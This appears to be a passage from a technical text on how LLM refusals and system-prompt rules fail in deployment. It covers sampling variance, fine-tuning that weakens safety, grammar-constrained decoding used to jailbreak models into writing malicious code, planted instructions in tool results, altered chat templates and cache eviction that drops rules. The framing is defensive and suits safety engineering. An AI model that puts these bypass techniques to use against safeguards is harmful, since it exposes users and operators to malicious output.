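In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much refusals vary in newer models under ordinary settings. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. (A seed is the number that starts the sampler's random draws.) Another model labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed.

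Part of this variation is between refusal and partial help. When Larsen merged the two labels, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Stability also varied by topic. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label, which was true of 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text and none of the 15 about self-harm. Copyright requests therefore inflate the headline figure, but 22% of the requests about hacking were also unstable.

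Averaged over the models, the share of requests that flipped between seeds was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The share at temperature 0 should have been zero because the sampler always takes the top token, but rounding on graphics processors can differ from run to run, and a tiny difference in logits can change the top token. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader also added noise, giving conflicting labels to identical text in at least 9 of the 81 flips that Larsen recorded for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.

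More flipping did not mean more compliance overall. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, and Larsen suspects that the replies there were less coherent. Another possible reason, suggested by the two-opening formula, is that higher temperatures move every request's chance of compliance toward 50%. For example, if the complying opening has the higher logit by 3, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers compliance from 95.3% to 81.8%. Average compliance can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many requests the model would have answered anyway.

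In Larsen's data, the risk is also spread unevenly. At least one of the 20 replies complied in 454 of the 3,504 pairs of request and model, or 13%, and none did in the other 87%. In half of the 454 pairs, an attacker could expect compliance within about two attempts. Real models thus resemble the uneven case above more than the even one, at least for plain requests without a jailbreak. Whether larger models behave the same way is unknown.

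Larsen recommends at least three draws per request, and more at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single draw matched the most common label of five draws 90.3% of the time, and three draws matched it 94.8% of the time. Matching the most common label is a suitable target for measuring what the model usually does, but it is too lenient for a safety contract. A request that gets 13 refusals and 7 harmful answers counts as refused, even though an attacker who can retry will soon get a harmful answer.

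Some interfaces now fix the sampling settings. Anthropic rejects any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature and 0.99 as the only permitted top-p. Fixed settings make a published refusal rate easier to rely on, since callers cannot move away from the tested settings. However, callers also cannot use temperature 0, where refusals were most stable in Larsen's tests. Fixing the settings also does not address the risk from repeated draws, which requires a limit on retries or a check on the finished reply.

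### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Builders often fine-tune a model, training it further on examples from their own field. This changes the weights, so the developer's refusal figures no longer apply. Qi and colleagues found that the early tokens are again the weak point. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

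Fine-tuning on harmless data can also do damage, though much less predictably. The same model's rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after fine-tuning on conversation summaries, but only to 3.3% after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed below 3% on all three harmless datasets tested.

They reduced the damage by holding the first five tokens close to the original model. Their method multiplies the training signal at position t by a weight:

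$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\beta_t \Delta_t}}, \qquad \Delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the method limits change at position t. At the start the two models are equal and every weight is 1. If fine-tuning makes the training token 2.7 times as likely as it was originally, then $\Delta_t = -1$. At the second to fifth tokens, where $\beta_t = 2$, the weight is then 0.24 and further change is slow. After the fifth token, where $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is 0.95 and learning is almost unrestricted. Fine-tuning on the summary dataset with this method raised the attack success rate to only 3.2%, and the model learned the task nearly as well.

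Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how repeatable such measurements are. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general question-and-answer datasets without safety content, five times each with different seeds, and sent every version 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests fulfilled in every case. After four passes over one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending only on the seed. A builder who trains one model and tests it once could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a mitigation.

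The fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, although the ranges over the five seeds overlapped considerably. The Mistral models showed no discernible difference between the two temperatures. Given these results and Larsen's, a tester cannot assume that the highest temperature is the worst case or that a finding for one model family holds for another.

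Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the model names they link to belong to the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, the increase may partly reflect models learning to follow requests, including harmful ones, rather than losing a trained refusal. Qi and colleagues started from safety-trained models, so their results do not have this problem.

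Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's own service, and the model then fulfilled a smaller share of unsafe requests. They infer that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model runs, but they could not tell from outside which layer caused the drop.

### What a probability bound certifies

Testing can only estimate how often a model complies, so some researchers try to bound that probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) covers the probability p that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt, given a fixed sampler, maximum length and test for harm. The paper gives two kinds of bound on p, only one of which is proven.

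The upper bound is statistical and uses a standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval. If n independent replies are all harmless, then with 95% confidence

$$p \le 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

If 100 sampled replies are all harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 3.6%. With 1,000 harmless replies it is 0.37%, and getting it below one in a million takes about 3.7 million. With retries, even a rate of 0.37% per draw gives a 31% chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 draws.

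Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on p. They treat all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. Their program searches the tree for harmful replies, guided by a direction in the model's internal state that tends to accompany harmful text. Each time it finds a harmful beginning, it adds its probability to a running total. Since p is the sum over all harmful replies, a total over some of them can't exceed it, so the bound holds even if a poor guide makes the total small.

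This works only if harm is a safety property in the technical sense explained earlier, meaning that no continuation can repair a reply once its beginning counts as harmful. A model that starts to comply and then recovers still fails if the harm test flagged the opening.

In one experiment, the program examined a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 1, with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful reply. The search proved that p was at least 0.00004%, and the statistical upper bound was 5.2%, so the possible values of p span five orders of magnitude.

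The proved bound therefore certifies only a minimum risk, so it cannot show that a model is safe. It can refute a claim that the model never gives a harmful reply to that prompt, and it supplies examples for further training. The bound applies only to the stated prompt, sampler and harm test. At temperature 0.2, the proved minimum for the same prompt was about a trillion times smaller. The harm test was a list of three terms, so it would have counted a warning that mentioned one of them as harmful and missed a harmful reply that used none of them. An operator who faces unknown users would need bounds over many prompts, which Nazeri and colleagues leave to future work.

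### What to record with a refusal rate

A refusal rate is usable in a contract only if another team could reproduce the conditions under which it was measured. The invented record below has the necessary entries.

| Entry | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version 3.1 with checksum, no fine-tuning | Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals |
| Template | Developer's template with checksum, no system prompt, no prefill | The model learned to refuse after particular markers, and mainly in its first tokens |
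| Precision | 16-bit weights and KV cache, with server version and hardware | Small numerical differences can change the top token |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, no top-p or top-k, at most 512 tokens | They set the chance of a compliant opening and how much of the reply the grader sees |
| Draws | 20 per request, with different seeds | One draw hides requests that fail occasionally |
| Grader | Named model and version, temperature 0 | A grader can label identical replies differently |
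| Result | 0.9% of replies harmful; 4% of requests with at least one harmful reply in 20 | The first figure describes a single reply, the second a user who retries |

Tests should cover every decoding setting a caller can choose, including extreme combinations, as Fraser and colleagues advise. If an interface accepts temperatures up to 2 but the tests stopped at 1, the operator can test the rest of the range or have the server reject requests with temperatures above 1.

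## Constraining the output format without removing the refusal

Temperature and cut-offs make a refusal more or less likely, but a grammar can make it impossible because of how the engine masks tokens.

Let L be the permitted language, meaning the set of all complete replies that fit the format. Let $A_t$ be the set of tokens that could still lead to a reply in L at position t. Once the engine has blocked all the others, the softmax gives:

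$$P_L(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[y_t \in A_t]}{\sum_{v \in A_t} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The probability of a whole reply is again the product over its tokens. Any reply outside L includes at least one token that the engine blocks (possibly the end token, if the reply would stop too early), so its product contains a zero. Now let R be the set of all replies that refuse. If no refusal belongs to the permitted language, then

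$$R \cap L = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_{y \in R} P_L(y \mid x) = 0$$

This holds for any probabilities P that the model assigns, so no amount of safety training can change it.

The refusal's share of the probability then goes to whatever the grammar still permits. Suppose that a model, asked for a malicious program, refuses in words 97% of the time, writes harmful code 2% of the time and writes harmless code 1% of the time. Each kind of reply opens with a different token, and a code grammar blocks the refusal's opening. The remaining 3% is rescaled to 100%, so the probability of harmful code rises from 2% to about 67%. In general, if h and s are the free-text probabilities of harmful and harmless code, the grammar yields harmful code with probability h/(h + s), a formula that does not include the refusal rate.

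| Model | Refusal | Harmful code | Harmless code | Harmful code under the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| Trained to refuse more often | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Trained to prefer harmless code | 97% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3% |

The second model appears ten times safer than the first in a free-text test but is no safer under the grammar. The third refuses no more often than the original, but it is the only one that remains safe under the grammar.

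### Ten models under a Python grammar

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li sent malicious coding requests to ten models, with and without an ordinary Python grammar. They ran four Qwen2.5 models and LLaMA3-8B themselves. They used OpenAI's API for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and the API of Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, for GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. The requests came from two benchmarks, 182 from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. The researchers left out the versions with added jailbreak text, so the grammar was the only attack.

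Another model judged every reply on two measures. The attack success rate counts replies with harmful content, and a stricter measure counts only code that appears to fulfill the request. The table gives averages over both benchmarks and three runs.

| Models | Harmful content, free | Harmful content, grammar | Code matches request, free | Code matches request, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 54.92% | 81.82% | 36.61% | 54.58% |
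| Five models served by API | 22.00% | 67.39% | 11.04% | 36.62% |

The local models complied with more than half of the requests even without a grammar, so the grammar had fewer refusals to remove. On RMCBench, LLaMA3-8B's compliance rose only from 60.26% to 63.37%, while that of MiniMax-M2.5, which refused most of the same requests in free text, rose from 15.38% to 84.62%. The grammar raised the two averages by 27 and 45 points, compared with 16 and 18 for the most effective of the six existing jailbreaks tested. Grammars for C++ and Java worked about as well as the one for Python on the two models tested.

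People checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 87% on the first measure and 85% on the second. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but errors of that size are very unlikely to explain the average increases.

The refusal contract's assumption about output forms failed here. The failure was less complete than in the toy case because Python permits comments and text strings, where a model could in principle decline. Zhang, Lu and Li attribute the result to safety training that consists almost entirely of refusals in ordinary prose. A model trained that way has never learned which of the remaining forms to use for a refusal.

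The two GPT-5 models were a partial exception. Their attack success rates under the grammar stayed between 50% and 56%, and both models often answered with `pass`, the Python statement that does nothing. That reply is safe, but whoever supplies the grammar can exclude it. When `pass` was removed, GPT-5's rate on RMCBench rose from 55.49% to 70.30%, and GPT-5-mini's from 53.48% to 63.75%. A grammar could block refusals written as comments in the same way.

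### Teaching a model to be safe in code

The repair that Zhang, Lu and Li propose gives the model many harmless things to write. It uses *direct preference optimization*, a training method that shows the model pairs of replies to the same request, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

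Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the method reacts to a difference. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

Ordinary refusal training pairs a refusal with a harmful reply. The repair instead uses two kinds of pair. In the first, a refusal in words is preferred to harmless code, so the model still refuses whenever it can use words. In the second, harmless code is preferred to harmful code, which matters when the grammar blocks refusals in words. The harmless snippets are drawn at random from a large public collection and have no connection to the request. Each of 2,000 malicious requests was paired with five snippets, so the model saw varied structures instead of one template.

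The researchers applied both kinds of training to three models. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Model | Training | Free text | Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None added | 28.36% | 83.11% |
| | Ordinary refusals | 5.41% | 77.39% |
| | Repair | 2.08% | 5.57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 71.88% | 84.28% |
| | Ordinary refusals | 34.33% | 45.53% |
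| | Repair | 22.60% | 5.61% |
| LLaMA3-8B | None added | 54.46% | 66.74% |
| | Ordinary refusals | 9.52% | 46.64% |
| | Repair | 4.82% | 7.87% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B behaves much like the second model in the toy table. Refusal training cut its rate of harmful content in free text by four-fifths but barely changed the rate under the grammar. The same training helped the other two models considerably more under the grammar, perhaps because the training pairs also make harmful code less likely relative to harmless code. A good score in one setting doesn't reliably indicate a good score in the other. After the repair, Qwen2.5-7B was four times as likely to give harmful content in free text as under the grammar.

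To test whether an attacker could also remove the new behavior, the researchers had another model tighten the grammar for up to ten rounds, each time trying to exclude the harmless code it had just seen. The highest resulting rate was 12.64%, and the rate fell in two of six cases. A grammar that excludes varied harmless code also excludes much of what a malicious program needs. The test counted only the reply from the last round, so an attacker who kept every reply and picked the best would probably do somewhat better.

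The effect on benign coding depended on the model. On two sets of programming exercises, the average share solved at the first attempt went from 68.60% to 66.94% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 49.29% to 51.53% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell substantially for LLaMA3-8B, from 53.70% to 46.92%. The repair also included 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve skill, which probably explain the one gain. The exercises are general, so they do not measure how often a security engineer with a legitimate request would receive irrelevant code.

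That last possibility matters because the repaired model's output doesn't indicate that it has declined. The caller receives a valid program that does something else, and an application that runs returned code automatically will run it. The repair suits developers who release open weights, since it stays in place when someone else configures the server. A host that controls its own interface can return a more informative response.

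### Masking and true conditioning

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a grammar engine that masks token by token does not draw from the model's valid replies in proportion to how likely the model was to give them. Sampling in that proportion is called conditioning on validity.

One experiment prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, for a binary string ending in 1, using a grammar that accepts only 00000 or any five-digit binary string beginning with 1. The model's output ended in 1 about 90% of the time without the grammar, but only 30% of the time with it. The model assigned about equal probability to 0 and 1 as the first digit, and the engine permitted both because 00000 is valid. After a first digit of 0, the engine allowed only four more zeros. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect for a model with no preference among the 17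 valid strings. Each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking invalid digits produces 00000 half the time.

True conditioning would weight each token by the chance that the reply turns out valid:

$$Q(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1}) \cdot c(w_{1:i})$$

The factor $c(w_{1:i})$ is the probability that the model, continuing without constraints from this point, would produce a string in the permitted language. Masking replaces this factor with 1 whenever any valid continuation exists, however improbable. Computing the exact value is infeasible for a real model because it requires summing over all possible continuations, with a separate run of the network for each.

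Park and colleagues approximate it by learning from earlier samples. After drawing 00000, their algorithm records how much probability the engine discarded and lowers its estimate of c for a leading 0 to almost zero, so later samples rarely begin with 0. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge on them as samples accumulate. But the first sample is no better than one from ordinary masking, so the method is of limited use to a service that draws one reply per request. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes a different sampling scheme for the same purpose.

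The usual methods for speeding up generation do not remove the distortion. In speculative decoding, a faster process drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that such systems sample from the masked distribution rather than the conditional one when a grammar constrains the output.

Correcting the distortion would not restore refusals. Rejection sampling, for example, conditions exactly on validity by drawing complete replies from the unconstrained model until one is valid, so it discards every refusal. In the toy case, this takes 33 draws on average, and the accepted program is harmful 67% of the time.

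The distortion does make the result harder to predict. A Python engine may permit the first token of a refusal, because "I" could begin a variable name, and block only the next word. Suppose that 97% of free replies begin with "I" and that one in a thousand of those is a valid program. Another 2% of replies are harmful programs with other openings, and the remaining 1% are harmless programs with other openings. Conditioning would give programs that begin with "I" a share of 3%, the other harmful programs 65% and the other harmless ones 32%. Masking gives programs that begin with "I" a share of 97%. The model almost never writes such programs unprompted, so its free-text behavior is weak evidence of how many would be harmful. As with prefill, it has to continue from an opening it would normally complete differently. Testers can only find out how many are harmful by running the harmful requests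 under the grammar that will be in use.

Training the model with the grammar switched on addresses the quality problem more directly. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and improves greedy decoding under a grammar by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes. This training changes the weights, so a builder who uses it has to measure refusals again.

### What the format guarantee covers

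A correct grammar engine guarantees that every reply that finishes normally conforms to the grammar. This is valuable to an application that parses the reply, and few other layers offer a guarantee as exact. The guarantee does not cover whether the content is true, useful or safe. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fill a schema when the input is unrelated to the schema.

Commercial services also qualify the guarantee, according to their documentation from August to November 2026. A reply that reaches its length limit may stop in the middle of a record. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalization of values from a fixed list and advises ignoring case when comparing them. Another parser differential arises if a permission check ignores case but the program behind it does not, because the two can then interpret the same value differently.

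Services differ in which schema constraints they enforce. OpenAI can enforce a maximum value for a number, except with fine-tuned models. Anthropic's interface rejects a schema that contains a maximum, so the application has to enforce a refund limit itself. Fireworks AI enforces a text pattern only if its engine can compile it. Otherwise, the field accepts any text and the request succeeds without an error, even if the developer was relying on the pattern for safety, such as to keep out web addresses.

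Whether a format constraint preserves refusals also depends on which parts of the output it covers. Anthropic applies the grammar for a reply only to the final text, so the model can reason freely beforehand, and tool calls need a separate setting. A correctly formatted tool call may still be unauthorized, which permission checks outside the model should catch. At Fireworks AI, forcing a JSON schema turns off the model's reasoning output. The model may then miss a harmful request it would have recognized while reasoning, although no test has isolated this effect.

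| Provider | Who supplies the format | How a refusal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Caller, as a JSON schema | A message that overrides the schema, with its own stop reason |
| OpenAI | Caller, as a JSON schema or as a grammar for a custom tool | A separate field, documented for JSON schemas |
| Fireworks AI | Caller, as a JSON schema or a grammar | The guide to structured outputs describes no separate field |

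### Keeping a way to refuse

A builder can put the refusal inside the format, so that every reply is either an answer or a refusal with a reason. The permitted language then contains refusals, and the zero in the derivation disappears, but a refusal may still be unlikely. Suppose that in free text a model refuses in prose 97% of the time, writes an answer record 2% of the time and writes a refusal record 0.1% of the time, because the prompt doesn't mention refusal records. Masking removes the prose and leaves an answer 95% of the time. Fireworks AI cautions that a model does not automatically see the schema that the engine enforces, so the builder should describe the refusal option in the prompt and then measure how often the model uses it.

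The branch also has to come first, because if the refusal is a field at the end of the record, the model reaches it only after writing the steps. OpenAI's models write fields in schema order. Anthropic's models write all required fields before any optional one, so an optional refusal field at the top of the schema would appear near the end of the reply. OpenAI does not accept a choice between alternatives at the outermost level of a schema, but the builder can put the choice between answer and refusal inside a single outer field.

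A separate refusal channel, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, avoids these details. OpenAI has had one since *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced the feature. Anthropic's also gives the policy category behind each refusal. With Anthropic, a schema's wording can itself trigger a refusal, for example when a field asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning.

The channel works only if the application reads it. Many applications parse the reply and retry when parsing fails, and OpenAI suggests retries for its older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema. If the application treats a refusal as a parsing failure, it unintentionally performs rejection sampling. With the toy model's 3% chance of code per draw, ten attempts produce a program 26% of the time, and two-thirds of those programs are harmful. The application should therefore check for a refusal before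 it checks the format, and should not retry a refusal as though it were a formatting error.

A documented way to refuse in one output format is weak evidence that a model can refuse in another. GPT-5 gave harmful content for about half of the malicious requests under a code grammar, even though OpenAI documents a refusal field for JSON schemas. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that callers can attach their own grammar to a custom tool. By default, the model can refuse in ordinary text instead of calling a tool, but it loses that option if the builder requires a tool call on every turn.

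Both the branch and the fixed safe reply fail if an attacker writes the schema. A builder whose product sits between users and the model can prevent this by keeping a fixed set of schemas on its own server and never constructing one from user input. The shop's assistant needs perhaps a dozen schemas. The builder can test each with the same harmful requests and treat a new schema as a change to the stack. Companies that sell direct access to a model can't do this, because custom formats are part of what their customers pay for. Google, for example, lets callers supply a JSON schema for its Gemini models. These companies could inspect each schema along with its prompt, but in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that attacks that split harmful intent between the two still succeeded 75.8% of the time against a guard that audited both.

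The remaining option is to check the finished output. The check can then judge what the reply contains rather than predict it from the prompt and the schema. It works regardless of who wrote the format or how the weights were trained, as long as the host runs it and the user cannot switch it off. Zhang, Lu and Li exclude defenses outside the weights from their setting because people who run a model locally control the server and because checks add delay. A host that can accept some delay can still use a check, but it should also preserve the refusal, since otherwise the check has far more to catch.

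## Stating rules in the system prompt: templates, instruction priority and cache compression

A builder who can't retrain the model or restrict its output format can still write rules in the system prompt. For example, the builder might tell the shop's assistant, "Never promise a refund of more than 50 euros." Such a rule takes a minute to write and can cover anything a sentence can describe.

However, it is not an access rule. Payment software with a limit of 50 euros rejects a larger refund whatever the customer says. A system prompt is only text at the start of the model's input, and it affects a reply y only through the probability

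$$P(y \mid s, u, d)$$

where s is the system prompt, u the user's text and d any data the model reads, such as a shipping record. Adding a rule to s should make replies that break it less likely. It does not give them a probability of zero, as a grammar mask would, and text in u or d can make them more likely again. The rule's strength depends on how the developer trained the model to weigh these sources, and on whether s reaches the model complete and correctly marked.

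### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues formalized the *instruction hierarchy*, under which a model that receives conflicting instructions should follow the one from the higher-priority source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt first, followed by the user, conversation history and tool results. Developers typically train models specifically to follow this order, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). If that training worked perfectly, a model would follow even a bland system prompt over conflicting instructions hidden in a web page.

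In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), researchers had another model rewrite half of the user prompts in their training data so that they conflicted with the system prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model they were training for following both prompts when these agreed. When the prompts conflicted, the model had to reject the conflicting part of the user's request and help with the rest. The unaltered half matters because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to ignore users.

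Teaching a model to "never follow instructions in tool results" would fail when a user legitimately asks it to work through a to-do list stored in a file. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* therefore treats no message as inherently an instruction or data. In its example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organization. The same email is plain data in one conversation and implies a request to share those details in another. The model has to use context to tell the two cases apart, and it can misjudge.

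*IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a reply follows its instructions. When system and user prompts conflicted, the judges tended to prefer replies that obeyed the user and violated the system prompt. Most judges did significantly worse than random guessing on examples from a source where such conflicts were frequent. A developer who used one of these judges to reward a model in training could teach the model to put user instructions above the system prompt, and a tester who relied on one could report a broken rule as a success.

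### How often operator instructions prevail

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured instruction priority in 32 model configurations, using 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without. In one group of scenarios, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the other, the user sets an ordinary task, and a tool result contains an unauthorized instruction. The researchers, who work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, ran each scenario five times. Their grader agreed with human labels on all 300 replies they checked.

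| Model | Follows system prompt over user | Follows user over tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

When instructions did not conflict, the models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the scenarios on average, so they could nearly always do the tasks. The two columns are strongly correlated, but Grok's scores show that a model that follows its system prompt when users contradict it may still follow instructions planted in data. The work dates from July 2026, so it does not cover GPT-6.2, and newer models may do better.

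Models followed some rules much more reliably than others. They stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time. When the system prompt forbade all tool calls, they complied only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% when it forbade one particular tool. The blanket ban is also the easiest of these rules to enforce in software, since a builder can leave the tools out of the request. Instructions planted in tool results most often succeeded in changing the form of the reply, such as its language. Models kept to the requirements on form in 49.8% of those scenarios, but protected confidential information in 80.3%.

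Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance against users from 78.3% to 93.2%. The average fell to 85.0% with an even stricter version that also prescribed the exact refusal to give. Replies had to contain that refusal to pass, so the drop does not show that models broke the original rule more often.

For instructions planted in tool results, McCauley and colleagues varied what the system prompt said about trusting tools:

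| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| GLM 5 | 61.4% | 70.9% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

The same detailed warning improved Grok's result by 58 points but did not improve Qwen's. A builder who switches models therefore cannot assume that the same system prompt rule will still work.

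These percentages describe a fixed set of attempts, each with a single user message. A real user can rephrase a request and try again over several turns, so even a rule with 98% compliance cannot be relied on to prevent an action that must never happen. The payment software should enforce the refund limit, and restricting what the application lets the model do with untrusted data protects against planted instructions better than a rule in the prompt does.

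### The chat template as a layer

Like the refusal contract, any claim about instruction priority depends on keeping the chat template used in training, because the model distinguishes the operator's text from the user's by their role markers.

A serving template can differ from the training template in ways that are hard to notice, because the assistant will usually still answer fluently. The template might omit the marker that ends a turn, or it might have no system role and place the operator's rules inside the first user message, where nothing marks them as more important than the user's own words. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* notes that earlier work on a flaw called ChatBug showed that a mismatch between the two formats can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Other work found that planted instructions succeed more often when their formatting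 imitates role markers, so keeping users from producing the real markers, as recommended earlier, removes only part of the problem.

Many templates are also programs, with conditions and loops, that run on every request. They handle tool descriptions, images and reasoning modes, so hosts have good reasons to edit them. A small fix for tool calls can alter the text around every system prompt. A template therefore needs the same treatment as the weights: a version number, a checksum, a review of each change, and a rerun of the refusal and priority tests before release.

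Builders who download open models often get the template from someone other than the developer. Developers typically release weights at full precision, and volunteers make the quantized files that most people run. The usual format for those files, GGUF, packs the weights and the template into one file. In April 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files with 3,130 distinct templates. No standard system proves where a template came from, and the scanners on such sites mainly check whether files are safe to load, not what a template adds to the prompt.

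*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* demonstrated that an altered template can change a model's behavior while the weights stay untouched. A checksum of the weights alone would not reveal the change. Nor does a checksum of the whole file settle the matter when a third party has quantized the model, because that file never matches the developer's original. The following checks do address it:

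- Extract the template from the file and have a program compare it with the one the developer published. Someone should read and approve every difference, since a few added lines are easy to miss in a long template.
- Run a fixed set of conversations through the template and compare the resulting tokens with a stored reference. This catches formatting errors in the serving program too, but it tests only the conditions that those conversations trigger.
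- Log the final text that goes to the model. A filter that screens user input runs before the template and cannot see what the template adds.

Only 3,130 distinct templates are in circulation, so a site could plausibly review them all once and flag any new one. Customers of a closed model can do none of this, because the provider applies the template on its own servers. They can only rerun their own tests and ask the provider to announce changes.

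### How cache compression drops part of a prompt

Even a well-worded rule with the right markers can disappear after the model has read it, because from then on the model works from the KV cache. For each earlier token, the cache holds two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. To produce the next token, each layer of the network computes a query q and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$o = \sum_{j \in I} \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \in I} e^{q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}\; v_j$$

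Here d is the length of the key, and I is the set of positions in the cache. Normally I includes every earlier token. The cache then grows with each token and takes up a lot of memory, so some hosts compress it by dropping, or *evicting*, a share of the entries. An evicted token gets a weight of zero and the others share its weight, much as a grammar mask redistributes the probability of forbidden tokens. (Quantizing the cache, by contrast, keeps every entry.)

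A system prompt is an obvious candidate for compression because the host can compress it once and reuse the result for every request. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested what happens to the instructions in it. They applied five eviction methods to Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B:

| Method | Entries it keeps | Instruction it tends to preserve |
|---|---|---|
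| StreamingLLM | The first four tokens and the most recent ones | The later one |
| H2O | Tokens that received the most attention from later tokens | The later one |
| SnapKV | Tokens to which the last few tokens attend most | The later one |
| TOVA | Tokens to which the very last token attends most | The prohibition, wherever it stands |
| K-Norm | Tokens whose keys have the smallest magnitude | The earlier one, slightly |

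These methods all select tokens that seem important to the text as a whole, regardless of where one instruction ends and the next begins. This works well enough when the text has one subject. But a system prompt often contains unrelated rules, and a method that scores tokens by their relevance to the last rule will discard the other rules.

Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens, of which the first 60 forbid the model to reveal its instructions and the other 140 describe its task. StreamingLLM would keep:

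| Share of entries dropped | Secrecy rule kept | Task instructions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 of 60 tokens | 140 of 140 tokens |
| 30% | 4 of 60 | 136 of 140 |
| 50% | 4 of 60 | 96 of 140 |
| 90% | 4 of 60 | 16 of 140 |

When the host drops 30% of the cache entries, it removes nearly all of the secrecy rule but little of the task instructions. The remaining entries were computed from the whole prompt, so they may retain some information about the rule, but the model can no longer attend to the rule directly.

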